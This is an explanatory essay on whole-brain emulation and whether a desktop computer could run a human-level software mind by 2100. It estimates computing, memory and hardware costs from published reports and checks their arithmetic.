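# Whole-brain emulation and human-level software on desktop computers by 2100

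## What is whole-brain emulation, and what does the desktop forecast claim?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would measure a brain in fine detail, turn the measurements into a computer model of its cells and their connections, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain does. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". Nobody has yet produced a complete emulation of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the standard version of the idea. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how far neuroscience had come since then.

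The desktop forecast is that before 2100 an ordinary desktop computer will be able to run a software mind, meaning a program with roughly the mental abilities of a human. The program might be a copy of a brain or an artificial intelligence that engineers designed. The fullest version of the forecast adds that such programs will be conscious and that a great many of them will run.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

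Brains process information with cells called neurons. A neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a spike (an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second) along its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with use. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity and think learning and memory depend on it, so an emulation without long-term plasticity could not form new memories.

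A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite counts of about 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The number of synapses is much less certain, with estimates for the whole brain ranging from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet, and gives 164 trillion, plus or minus 17 per cent. If that count is right, the lowest whole-brain estimates are too low. It also implies roughly ten thousand synapses for each cortical neuron, which is why synapses tend to account for more of the computing resources a brain model needs than neurons do. Most neurons are quiet most of the time, and recordings from human cortex and hippocampus often show average resting rates of between 0.5 and 4 spikes per second.

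### Emulation and simulation

In this field, an emulation of a brain matches the brain's outputs because it reproduces the brain's inner workings at some chosen level of detail. A simulation also matches the outputs but need not work the same way inside, though people often use the two words as synonyms in everyday speech.

Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction formally. Let x(t) stand for the state of the brain at time t, I for its inputs and O for its outputs. One rule, f, takes the brain from each state to the next, and another, g, produces the outputs:

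x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow so much that no model would track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the model does something the original could well have done.

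Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The program can imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the program would most likely make up something plausible, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction is about mechanism, not accuracy, so a crude emulation could predict a person's behaviour worse than a good simulation does.

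"Emulation" can also mean either a generic human mind or a copy of a particular person. In their success criteria, Sandberg and Bostrom rank a program that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning below one that recognisably copies an individual. Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many brains, as he writes in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. The desktop forecast requires only a generic human mind, which would be easier to achieve than preserving a particular person.

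### Measuring, modelling and running a brain

The work has three steps. The first is to measure the brain. Researchers record the activity of neurons in living animals, but they map the wiring in dead tissue, which they cut into very thin slices and image under a microscope. The resulting map of which neurons connect to which is called a connectome. The second step is to turn the measurements into a model. Software traces each cell through the images, identifies the synapses, and estimates how strongly each one acts. The third step is to run the model with a simulated body and environment that supply sensations and receive movements. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) counts four requirements because it lists the simulated body and environment separately.

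Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail at which a model could represent the brain. Near the top, a model represents only brain regions and the signals between them. The fourth level adds individual neurons and their spikes, the fifth adds the currents and ion channels in each part of a cell, and the sixth adds the concentrations of chemicals. Levels further down add proteins, then single molecules, and finally quantum interactions. Lower levels require less insight into how the brain functions, because the physics of small parts is comparatively simple, but they require vastly more measurement and computing.

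An emulation at any level above the lowest relies on what physicists call scale separation, which means that large-scale events don't depend on the details of much smaller ones. A simple model of laser light can ignore individual atoms because lasers have this property, but turbulent water lacks it. If the brain were like turbulent water, a model of neurons that left out their molecules would eventually stop behaving like a brain. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, most participants thought that levels four to six would suffice, while two suggested that early emulations might need levels eight or nine. The group was small and had an interest in the subject, and no experiment has settled the question since. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail among the field's central unsolved questions.

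### What the computer has to supply

To run a brain model, a computer needs enough speed, memory capacity, and memory bandwidth. Engineers measure speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers the machine performs each second. Memory capacity matters because the machine must hold the current state of every neuron and synapse. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can travel between the memory and the processor.

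A computer can calculate fast enough to emulate a brain but still lack the necessary memory or bandwidth. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would require roughly 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a recent data-centre chip, is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes. The shortfall in bandwidth can be even larger. Many brain models update every neuron and synapse each tenth of a millisecond. A program that read one terabyte of data at every step would move 10^16 bytes, or ten thousand terabytes, each second. Programs that update a synapse only when a spike arrives need far less bandwidth, since spikes are infrequent. Even so, Schons identifies data movement, not calculating speed, as the main computing bottleneck today.

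Running a mind at a tenth of human speed requires a tenth of the FLOP/s and a tenth of the bandwidth, but the same amount of memory. A forecast must therefore specify a speed. The natural choice is real time, with one second of the program's experience or behaviour for each second on the clock.

A desktop computer here means one that a single person can buy for a few thousand dollars and run from a household socket, drawing at most about 1.5 kilowatts. This includes a gaming computer with a powerful graphics card, but not a rack of data-centre chips or a cheap machine that sends the work to a data centre over the internet. Estimates of what a computer would need to run a human mind vary so widely (Sandberg and Bostrom's span fifteen powers of ten) that the choice between a desktop and a supercomputer matters less than one might expect.

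### Two routes to a software mind

Engineers could create a software mind by copying a brain or by designing an AI. Schons compares the second approach to the aeroplane, which flies with jet engines and a metal frame instead of feathers and flapping muscles. Today's large language models are examples of the second approach, since they reproduce some human behaviour with an architecture quite unlike the brain's.

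Copying a brain may require little understanding of thought. A programmer can write an emulator for an old games console by reproducing what its processor and memory do, without knowing how any particular game works. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that brains allow something similar, so a program with a complete inventory of a brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes should reproduce its intelligence too. However, this would take an enormous amount of measurement, and the computing power needed would depend on how many neurons and synapses the brain has, at least until someone learns to simplify the program.

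Designers of AI avoid both burdens and can use whatever methods suit computer hardware. A designed mind could need much less computing power than a copied one, or more. The online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. But an uncompetitive emulation could still run on a desktop, which is all the forecast requires.

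### Six claims in one forecast

Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, observed that forecasts often place emulation within a century but consider only a fraction of the technologies it would require, and that a single neglected technology could hold up all the others. The desktop forecast has the same weakness on a larger scale because it combines six claims, any of which could be false even if those before it are true.

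First, such software must be possible. Copying a brain requires that a computer can calculate whatever brain activity matters to behaviour, and that scale separation holds at some workable level. In a later working paper, Sandberg (2014) allowed that emulation might be infeasible even in theory. Designed AI needs weaker assumptions, so it could still be possible if emulation is not. Second, someone has to learn how to make the software, which for a copied brain means completing every step from microscopy to a running model. Third, the finished program's computing requirements must fall within a range that people can estimate now. If faithful copying needed the positions of single molecules, most current estimates would be irrelevant. Fourth, desktops must reach that range in speed, memory and bandwidth by 2100.

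The fifth claim is that the software is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. Sandberg and Bostrom make this a separate success criterion from the ability to fill a human job, because a program might pass every behavioural test and still count as conscious under some theories but not others. The last claim is that many copies of the software run. Copying a file is easy, but running many copies also requires hardware, a reason to use it this way, and permission.

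The table uses invented figures to show how the claims combine. The middle column gives the chance that each claim is true, assuming all those above it are.

| Claim | Invented probability | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Such software is possible | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Someone learns how to make it | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Its demands fall within the known range | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Desktops reach that range by 2100 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
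| The software is conscious | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Many copies run | 0.8 | 0.17 |

Each step in the forecast is more likely than not, but the whole forecast has about a one in six chance of being right. Someone could accept each step as likely and still be wrong to expect the conclusion.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast look too unlikely, because people seldom give a step a probability of 0.99, and anyone who divides a forecast into enough steps can make it look hopeless. The multiplication is valid only when each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true. Forecasters who judge each step separately will usually get the product wrong, because the steps share causes, most clearly the level of detail required. If simple model neurons suffice, brains are easier to copy and desktops can meet the lower computing demands sooner. Suppose there is an even chance of this,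 and that three steps each have a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it is not. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.7. Treating the steps as independent gives a probability of 0.34 for all three, but the correct figure is 0.43.

Having two routes also raises the odds, since the second claim needs only one of them to succeed. If copying had a 0.5 chance of success and design had a 0.6 chance, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 0.8. In practice they are related, because better AI speeds up the tracing of neurons in microscope images and could also remove much of the commercial reason for copying brains. Which route succeeds matters for later claims on the list, because someone who would readily call a copied human brain conscious may doubt that a designed program doing the same work is conscious.

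## How much computing would one human mind need?

The amount of computing needed depends mostly on whether the computer has to copy the workings of a brain or only match what a brain can do. Estimates for copying a brain range from about 10^15 FLOP/s to more than 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match what a brain can do.

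### The 2008 estimates, level by level

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements separately for most of their eleven levels of detail. At each level they counted the items a program would have to track, such as synapses or protein concentrations. They then assumed a number of bytes for each item, a number of updates per second and a number of operations per update, and multiplied. The table gives their results for a human brain running in real time. They gave no speed estimate for the two coarsest levels or for the quantum level.

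| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Single neurons, their spikes and synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 |
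| 9 | Positions of the complexes within the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The range that people usually quote from the report, 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, covers levels 3 to 9 and leaves out single molecules.

Level 4 shows how the method works. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 synapses and 10^11 neurons, with 1,000 updates per second and 10 operations per update:

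synapses: 10^15 × 10^3 × 10 = 10^19 FLOP/s

neurons: 10^11 × 10^3 × 10 = 10^15 FLOP/s

Neurons add only one part in ten thousand to the total, so it depends almost entirely on the number of synapses. The published table lists 10^18 for this level, but multiplying its own factors gives 10^19. Sandberg and Bostrom called their figures debatable and accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and a tenfold error matters little in a range this wide.

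An appendix to the report also misstates the memory needed for a detailed electrical model. It allows 14 bytes for each of 10^15 compartments (separately modelled pieces of neuron), which comes to about 10^17 bits, but it prints 1.12 × 10^28. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the printed number in 2025 as the top of the range for storage. The same appendix entry puts the speed at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s by allowing 1,200 operations per compartment per second. In the standard model of this kind, 1,200 operations simulate only about a millisecond of activity, so the speed should be about a thousand times higher. The corrected figure, 10^21, is much closer to the 10^22 in the main table.

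Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, which require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range. John Fiala, who brought the list of levels to the workshop, thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4. He thought that capturing the full contribution of ion channels, proteins and unreliable synapses to the brain's computing would probably take level 6 or finer. Others thought individual traits would need at least level 5. A generic human mind might need less, though nobody at the workshop estimated how much.

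The first emulation may also need more computing than later ones, because its builders won't yet know which details they can leave out. They can find out only by removing details from a working model and watching for changes.

Simulating a body and surroundings would add little to the computing needs of a mind that takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s. That would add substantially to the needs of a mind that takes 10^15, but a mind that only reads and writes text could do without it.

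### Two reference cases from 2025

The ten-thousandfold jump from level 4 to level 5 in the table comes from the choice of neuron model. The spiking model that needs the least computation is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. It tracks only the voltage, which rises with input, drains away over time, and resets after the neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley model also tracks the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels, and takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

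A multi-compartment model repeats that work for each part of the cell. Some have thousands of compartments per neuron, while others have only two to five, enough to represent how dendrites and the cell body influence each other. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed ten thousand compartments per neuron at level 5, which explains most of the difference between their 10^22 FLOP/s and the lower figures that follow.

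Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the requirements for two cases. The simpler one combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses at which each spike produces a current that rises and then fades. They call this a simplified lower bound. The more complex one uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments and synapses with short-term plasticity. Spikes use up a synapse's resources, which recover within seconds, so successive spikes in a rapid burst have less and less effect.

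Both cases omit long-term plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond) and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Without long-term plasticity, a program might hold a conversation but would never remember it, so both cases fall short of the software mind that the desktop forecast requires. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the complex case is not an upper bound, since a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

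The 2026 online essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a full calculation for the complex case. It takes the amount of computing needed per neuron and per synapse from the data that Zanichelli and colleagues published with their report. The program updates everything 10,000 times per second, and each synapse takes about eight operations per update.

| Component | Number | Operations per second for each | Total FLOP/s |
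|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10^14 | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10^10 | 3.45 million | 3 × 10^17 |

The total is 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it. Most of the inputs agree with the 2025 report. The computation per neuron is equivalent to 690 operations per millisecond for each compartment, well within the range for Hodgkin-Huxley models. The weakest input is the number of synapses. The calculation uses 170 trillion for the whole brain, barely more than the 164 trillion in the best count of the neocortex alone. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the published range, the total would be about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The computation per synapse is also less certain than the computation per neuron because, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, researchers have published far less about it.

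Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that such an emulation would need a large cluster but could run on machines like xAI's original Colossus, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They put that cluster's theoretical speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. Most of that speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, but a brain model consists mainly of scattered connections, which don't benefit from tensor cores. The essay therefore counts only the 67 trillion FLOP/s of each H100's ordinary circuits. At that rate Colossus would supply about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, half of what the emulation needs. Running it would take about 209,000 chips.

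### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

A program that updates every synapse 10,000 times per second does mostly unnecessary work. If a neuron fires once per second, 9,999 of every 10,000 updates to its synapses have no new spike to process. Event-driven computing skips those updates.

A program can leave a synapse alone between spikes because its behavior then is predictable. The three quantities in the short-term plasticity model decay or recover along exponential curves. A quantity that had the value x at the last spike, and that fades with time constant τ, has the value x × e^(−t/τ) after a time t. When the next spike arrives, the program can therefore calculate in one step what thousands of small updates would have produced. By the essay's estimate, this takes about 100 operations per spike, 75 of them for the three exponentials and the rest for applying the spike, passing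 on the current and bookkeeping. At one spike per second, a synapse then needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000. The total for all synapses falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The saving for the whole emulation is much smaller than that 800-fold figure. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so the program must still update them at every step, which takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Graphics chips also handle events inefficiently, because each spike goes to thousands of synapses scattered across memory. One benchmark suggests that this makes the synaptic work about three times slower. With tens of thousands of chips, many spikes would also have to travel between machines, and no published test covers that. The essay therefore allows for an overall saving of 10 to 50 times.

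With five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses could cut the human brain's total by a factor of at most about 47, because even removing all synaptic computation would leave the neurons' 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the cut would be several powers of ten, but their own figures for computation per neuron and per synapse don't support this. A larger reduction is possible only with neuron models that use less computation.

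The estimate of roughly 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain also appears to rely on event-driven synapses. It is based on 0.3 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron, and updating even a hundred synapses per neuron at every step would exceed that.

Some experimental chips are designed to work in this event-driven way. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have as many neurons as the brain, but matching its number of synapses would take around 1,300.

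### Memory, chips and cost per hour

The essay makes two more adjustments to reach its final estimate. It doubles the computing for long-term plasticity, which brings the starting point to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It then halves the result, assuming that most numbers can be stored in 16 bits instead of 32, since chips handle the shorter numbers about twice as fast. After the event-driven savings, the requirement is between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

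At that point memory limits the emulation before speed does. Event-driven computing saves no memory, because each synapse's state must be stored even when no spike is arriving. At 16 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Multiplying the 2025 report's mouse figure of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron by the number of human neurons gives a similar 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles the storage, and storing numbers with fewer bits offsets some of that increase, so the essay's estimate is 3 to 5 petabytes.

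Estimates of memory vary much less than estimates of speed. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed more synapses and fewer bytes per synapse, and arrived at 8 to 10 petabytes for levels 4 and 5. The two calculations were made eighteen years apart and differ by a factor of about three. Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be the harder problem, but Zanichelli and colleagues now say the harder problems are memory capacity and the links between chips.

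The essay measures computing power in H100-equivalents, an H100 being a chip with 80 gigabytes of fast memory. It estimates that one emulation running in real time would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour, with a central figure of $40,000, compared with about $200 per hour for a well-paid office worker. The same chips could run the emulation at up to about five times human speed, because updating the neurons takes only about 11 of the 100 microseconds available at each step.

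Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, wrote most of the appendix that contains these calculations, and the essay's author describes them as rough. The arithmetic mostly holds up, with three exceptions:

- The range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips doesn't follow from 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The lower figures assume that the program can delete the brain's weakest synapses, perhaps most of them, and still work. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation.
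- The calculation counts the benefit of shorter numbers twice, once as fewer operations and again as faster chips. The number of chips needed for speed alone should be about 9,000, not 5,000. This doesn't affect the final estimate, because memory requires more chips than that anyway.
- Memory bandwidth may still be a constraint. At one spike per second, the synapses need about 11 petabytes of data moved each second. The essay's central case of 20,000 chips can move 60 petabytes per second in theory, but only 6 to 18 if scattered reading reaches 10 to 30 per cent of the maximum, as the appendix itself assumes. At three spikes per second, those chips would fall short.

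None of these changes the rough estimate that, with present methods, a copied human brain at this level of detail would fill tens of thousands of data-centre chips, possibly a hundred thousand. If faithful copying required level 6, the estimate would be far too low.

All these figures are for running an emulation and exclude the computing needed to make one. Zanichelli and colleagues left out the computing needed to fit a model to brain recordings because the amount varies too much from case to case to estimate.

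### Matching what the brain can do

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task as well as a human brain, given the right software, of any design. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

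Carlsmith calls the first the mechanistic method. It estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in only as much detail as the tasks require. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom list in their survey of earlier work, is a simple example. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Carlsmith found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He saw some reasons for numbers above this range and others for numbers below it, and thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger.

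The functional method starts with the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain, a job computers can already do, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye that detects edges and motion before passing signals to the brain. From experience with robot vision, he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same job, updating the image ten times per second. He took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large, which gave 10^14 instructions per second. Ralph Merkle's version of the calculation gave 10^12 to 10^14.

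The retina method starts from working software, but each of its steps is open to doubt. A vision program may reproduce only part of what the retina does, and recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest that the retina's work takes more computing. The rest of the brain may also work differently. Its synapses store a lifetime of learning, for instance, while the retina's job involves little learning. The multiplier is uncertain too, because scaling by volume gives a different answer from scaling by the number of neurons or synapses. Carlsmith gave this method less weight than the mechanistic one, but he took similar estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low.

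The limit method uses physics to estimate the most computing a brain could do. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every useful step in the brain's computing erases at least one bit, and a computer can reproduce each step with about one operation, then roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough. Both assumptions are debatable, and Carlsmith didn't consider the method conclusive. But several experts were confident in arguments of this kind, and the other methods gave lower estimates.

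Carlsmith only briefly discussed the communication method, which uses the amount of information brain cells send one another as evidence of how much computing they do. He hadn't checked its estimates and included it mainly to encourage further work.

Taking the methods together, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He warned that his experts weren't a representative sample and probably leaned towards low numbers. He also assumed that the computer would have all the memory and bandwidth it needed, so a machine that reaches his figure may still be inadequate. Like the estimates for emulation, his figure excludes the computing needed to produce the software, which for AI can be enormous. Training one image-recognition program he cites took about a billion times as much computing as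 the program needs to classify a single picture.

### Why the answers are thousands of times apart

The complex emulation needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s before savings, which is 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. After savings, it still needs 300 to 1,000 times that figure. Dividing each total by the number of parts in the brain shows where the difference comes from.

A budget of 10^15 FLOP/s allows about six operations per second for each of 170 trillion synapses. That is enough to do something simple each time a spike arrives, if spikes arrive about once per second. The emulation uses 80,000 operations per synapse per second, nearly all of them on updates when no spike has arrived. Event-driven computing removes most of this part of the gap, bringing the total for synapses down to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

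The neurons account for most of what remains. Carlsmith's figure would allow each neuron about 12,000 operations per second even if the synapses needed none, while the five-compartment model uses 3.45 million. Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons would need between 4,000 and 40,000. An emulation with these simpler neurons and event-driven synapses would need about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in total before allowing for inefficient hardware, which is only about twenty times Carlsmith's figure. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the electrical detail inside each neuron matters.

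Someone copying a brain without understanding it has to include any detail that might matter, but someone trying to match its abilities can drop a detail as soon as the program performs well without it. Many of the 2008 estimates include so much detail that they exceed the limit Landauer's principle sets on the brain's own computing. Simulating every ion channel or protein means calculating a lot of physics that the brain may not use to think.

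Hardware further widens the gap between emulations and designed AI. Designed AI mostly performs dense matrix multiplications, which an H100's tensor cores can do at a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. An emulation limited to the chip's ordinary circuits would need about fifteen H100s to reach the same speed.

Carlsmith did not estimate memory, and other evidence on how much a designed mind would need varies widely. Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical work suggesting that a synapse stores between a quarter of a bit and five bits. At one to five bits each, 170 trillion synapses would hold 20 to 110 terabytes. An emulation needs petabytes because it must also record which neurons each synapse connects and keep track of the synapse's changing state. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people take in about two bits per second while awake and retain about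 a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime.

Programmers can sometimes save memory by recomputing data instead of storing it. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a very large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step. That works when a rule generates the connections, but no known rule can regenerate the wiring of a real brain, so a computer running a copy of one has to store it.

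## When could a desktop computer supply that much?

A good desktop computer in late 2026 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. That is a tenth of what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a human brain's abilities, and 3,000 to 10,000 times less than is needed to emulate a brain with detailed neurons. Its memory falls even further short. If hardware keeps improving at its best historical rates, a desktop could run such an emulation by about the 2060s. If prices fall only as fast as they have since 2008, it will take until about 2100 or later.

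### Forecasts from 1998 and 2005

Hans Moravec, whose retina calculation gave 10^14 instructions per second for a whole brain, predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that the price of a computer that fast would fall to about $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that price because he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what a person can do. He based the date on extending the trend in computer capacity, which had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

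Moravec was nearly right about speed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The match is rough, because an instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation, and it depends on using a graphics card. Ordinary processors delivered about a million instructions per second per dollar in 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom found that this figure grew tenfold every 5.6 years. At that rate, $1,000 would not buy Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second until about 2035.

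Moravec was badly wrong about memory. From the first electronic computers to the supercomputers of the 1990s, machines had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction they could perform per second, and he assumed that they always would. On that assumption, a computer that matched the brain's processing power would have 100 terabytes of memory. Ordinary desktop motherboards accept at most about 256 gigabytes, which is about 400 times less.

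In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his forecast changed. In 1974 he thought a brain needed 10^12 operations per second and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply them in ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the requirement to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it in 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 10^14, after scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The predicted date hardly changed, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

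The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was bolder. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by the end of that decade, and devices the size of a personal computer to have it by the end of the next. According to a timeline of his predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, and computers could simulate an entire human brain in 2025.

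Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in November 2011, so the supercomputer date was off by only a year or two. The desktop forecast failed, because $1,000 in 2020 bought a few hundred times less computing power than Kurzweil had predicted. Nvidia's $699 GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card performed about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that year. Nobody had emulated a human brain by the end of 2025.

Counting lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the RTX 5090, but that figure is for four-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros, which the chip can skip. A four-bit number can take only sixteen values. Many trained AI programs still work at that precision, but a neuron model adds up thousands of tiny voltage changes, and most of them would be lost to rounding.

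Kurzweil's next prediction is that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, according to the summary of his book in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). To match that at its launch price, the RTX 5090 would have to do ordinary arithmetic nearly 2,000 times faster. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the software mattered more.

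### The dates in the 2008 report

Sandberg and Bostrom instead asked when a million dollars would buy enough computing for each level of detail. They used two trends for speed per dollar, a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. For memory, they used a tenfold improvement every 4.8 years.

The supercomputer dates, which are the earlier and more quotable ones, contain a mistake. The report's formula starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, but its table gives 2008 as the year when *one* million dollars would buy that speed. Every date in the column is therefore a little over seven years too early, which is how long prices take to fall a hundredfold on this trend. The table below shows the printed dates and the dates the formula gives for an actual $1 million. The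 last column extends both speed trends to a $3,000 desktop, which Sandberg and Bostrom did not do.

| Level | Memory, $1 million | Speed, $1 million, supercomputer trend | Same, corrected | Speed, $1 million, ordinary computers | Speed, $3,000 desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (spiking neurons, 10^18 FLOP/s) | 2019 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 | 2036–2058 |
| 5 (ion channels, 10^22) | 2019 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 | 2051–2084 |
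| 6 (chemicals, 10^25) | 2029 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 | 2062–2103 |

Both forecasts for 2019 were wrong. The memory forecast implied a price of about 12 cents per gigabyte, but desktop memory cost around $4 per gigabyte that year, some thirty times as much. For speed, even the corrected date of 2026 was too early. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 9,500 RTX 5090 cards, which would cost $19 million at the launch price, not including the other hardware needed to run them. Zanichelli and colleagues give about $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer of the class of El Capitan, which performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, though it works with more precise numbers than the gaming cards do.

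The slower trend was too low. It predicted about 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar for 2025, but the RTX 5090 provided 5 × 10^10. The card was ten years ahead of the trend line for ordinary computers and three years behind the line for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted that cheap graphics hardware might bring an improvement of several powers of ten if programmers could adapt brain models to it.

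### A desktop in late 2026

The next table compares an RTX 5090 desktop with the H100, the data-centre chip used as the unit for the emulation estimates. It also includes the emulation with five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses and 3 to 5 petabytes of memory.

| | Desktop with RTX 5090 | One H100 | Emulation in real time | Desktop's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 1.05 × 10^14 | 6.7 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 3,000 to 10,000 times |
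| Fast memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 3 to 5 petabytes | 90,000 to 160,000 times |
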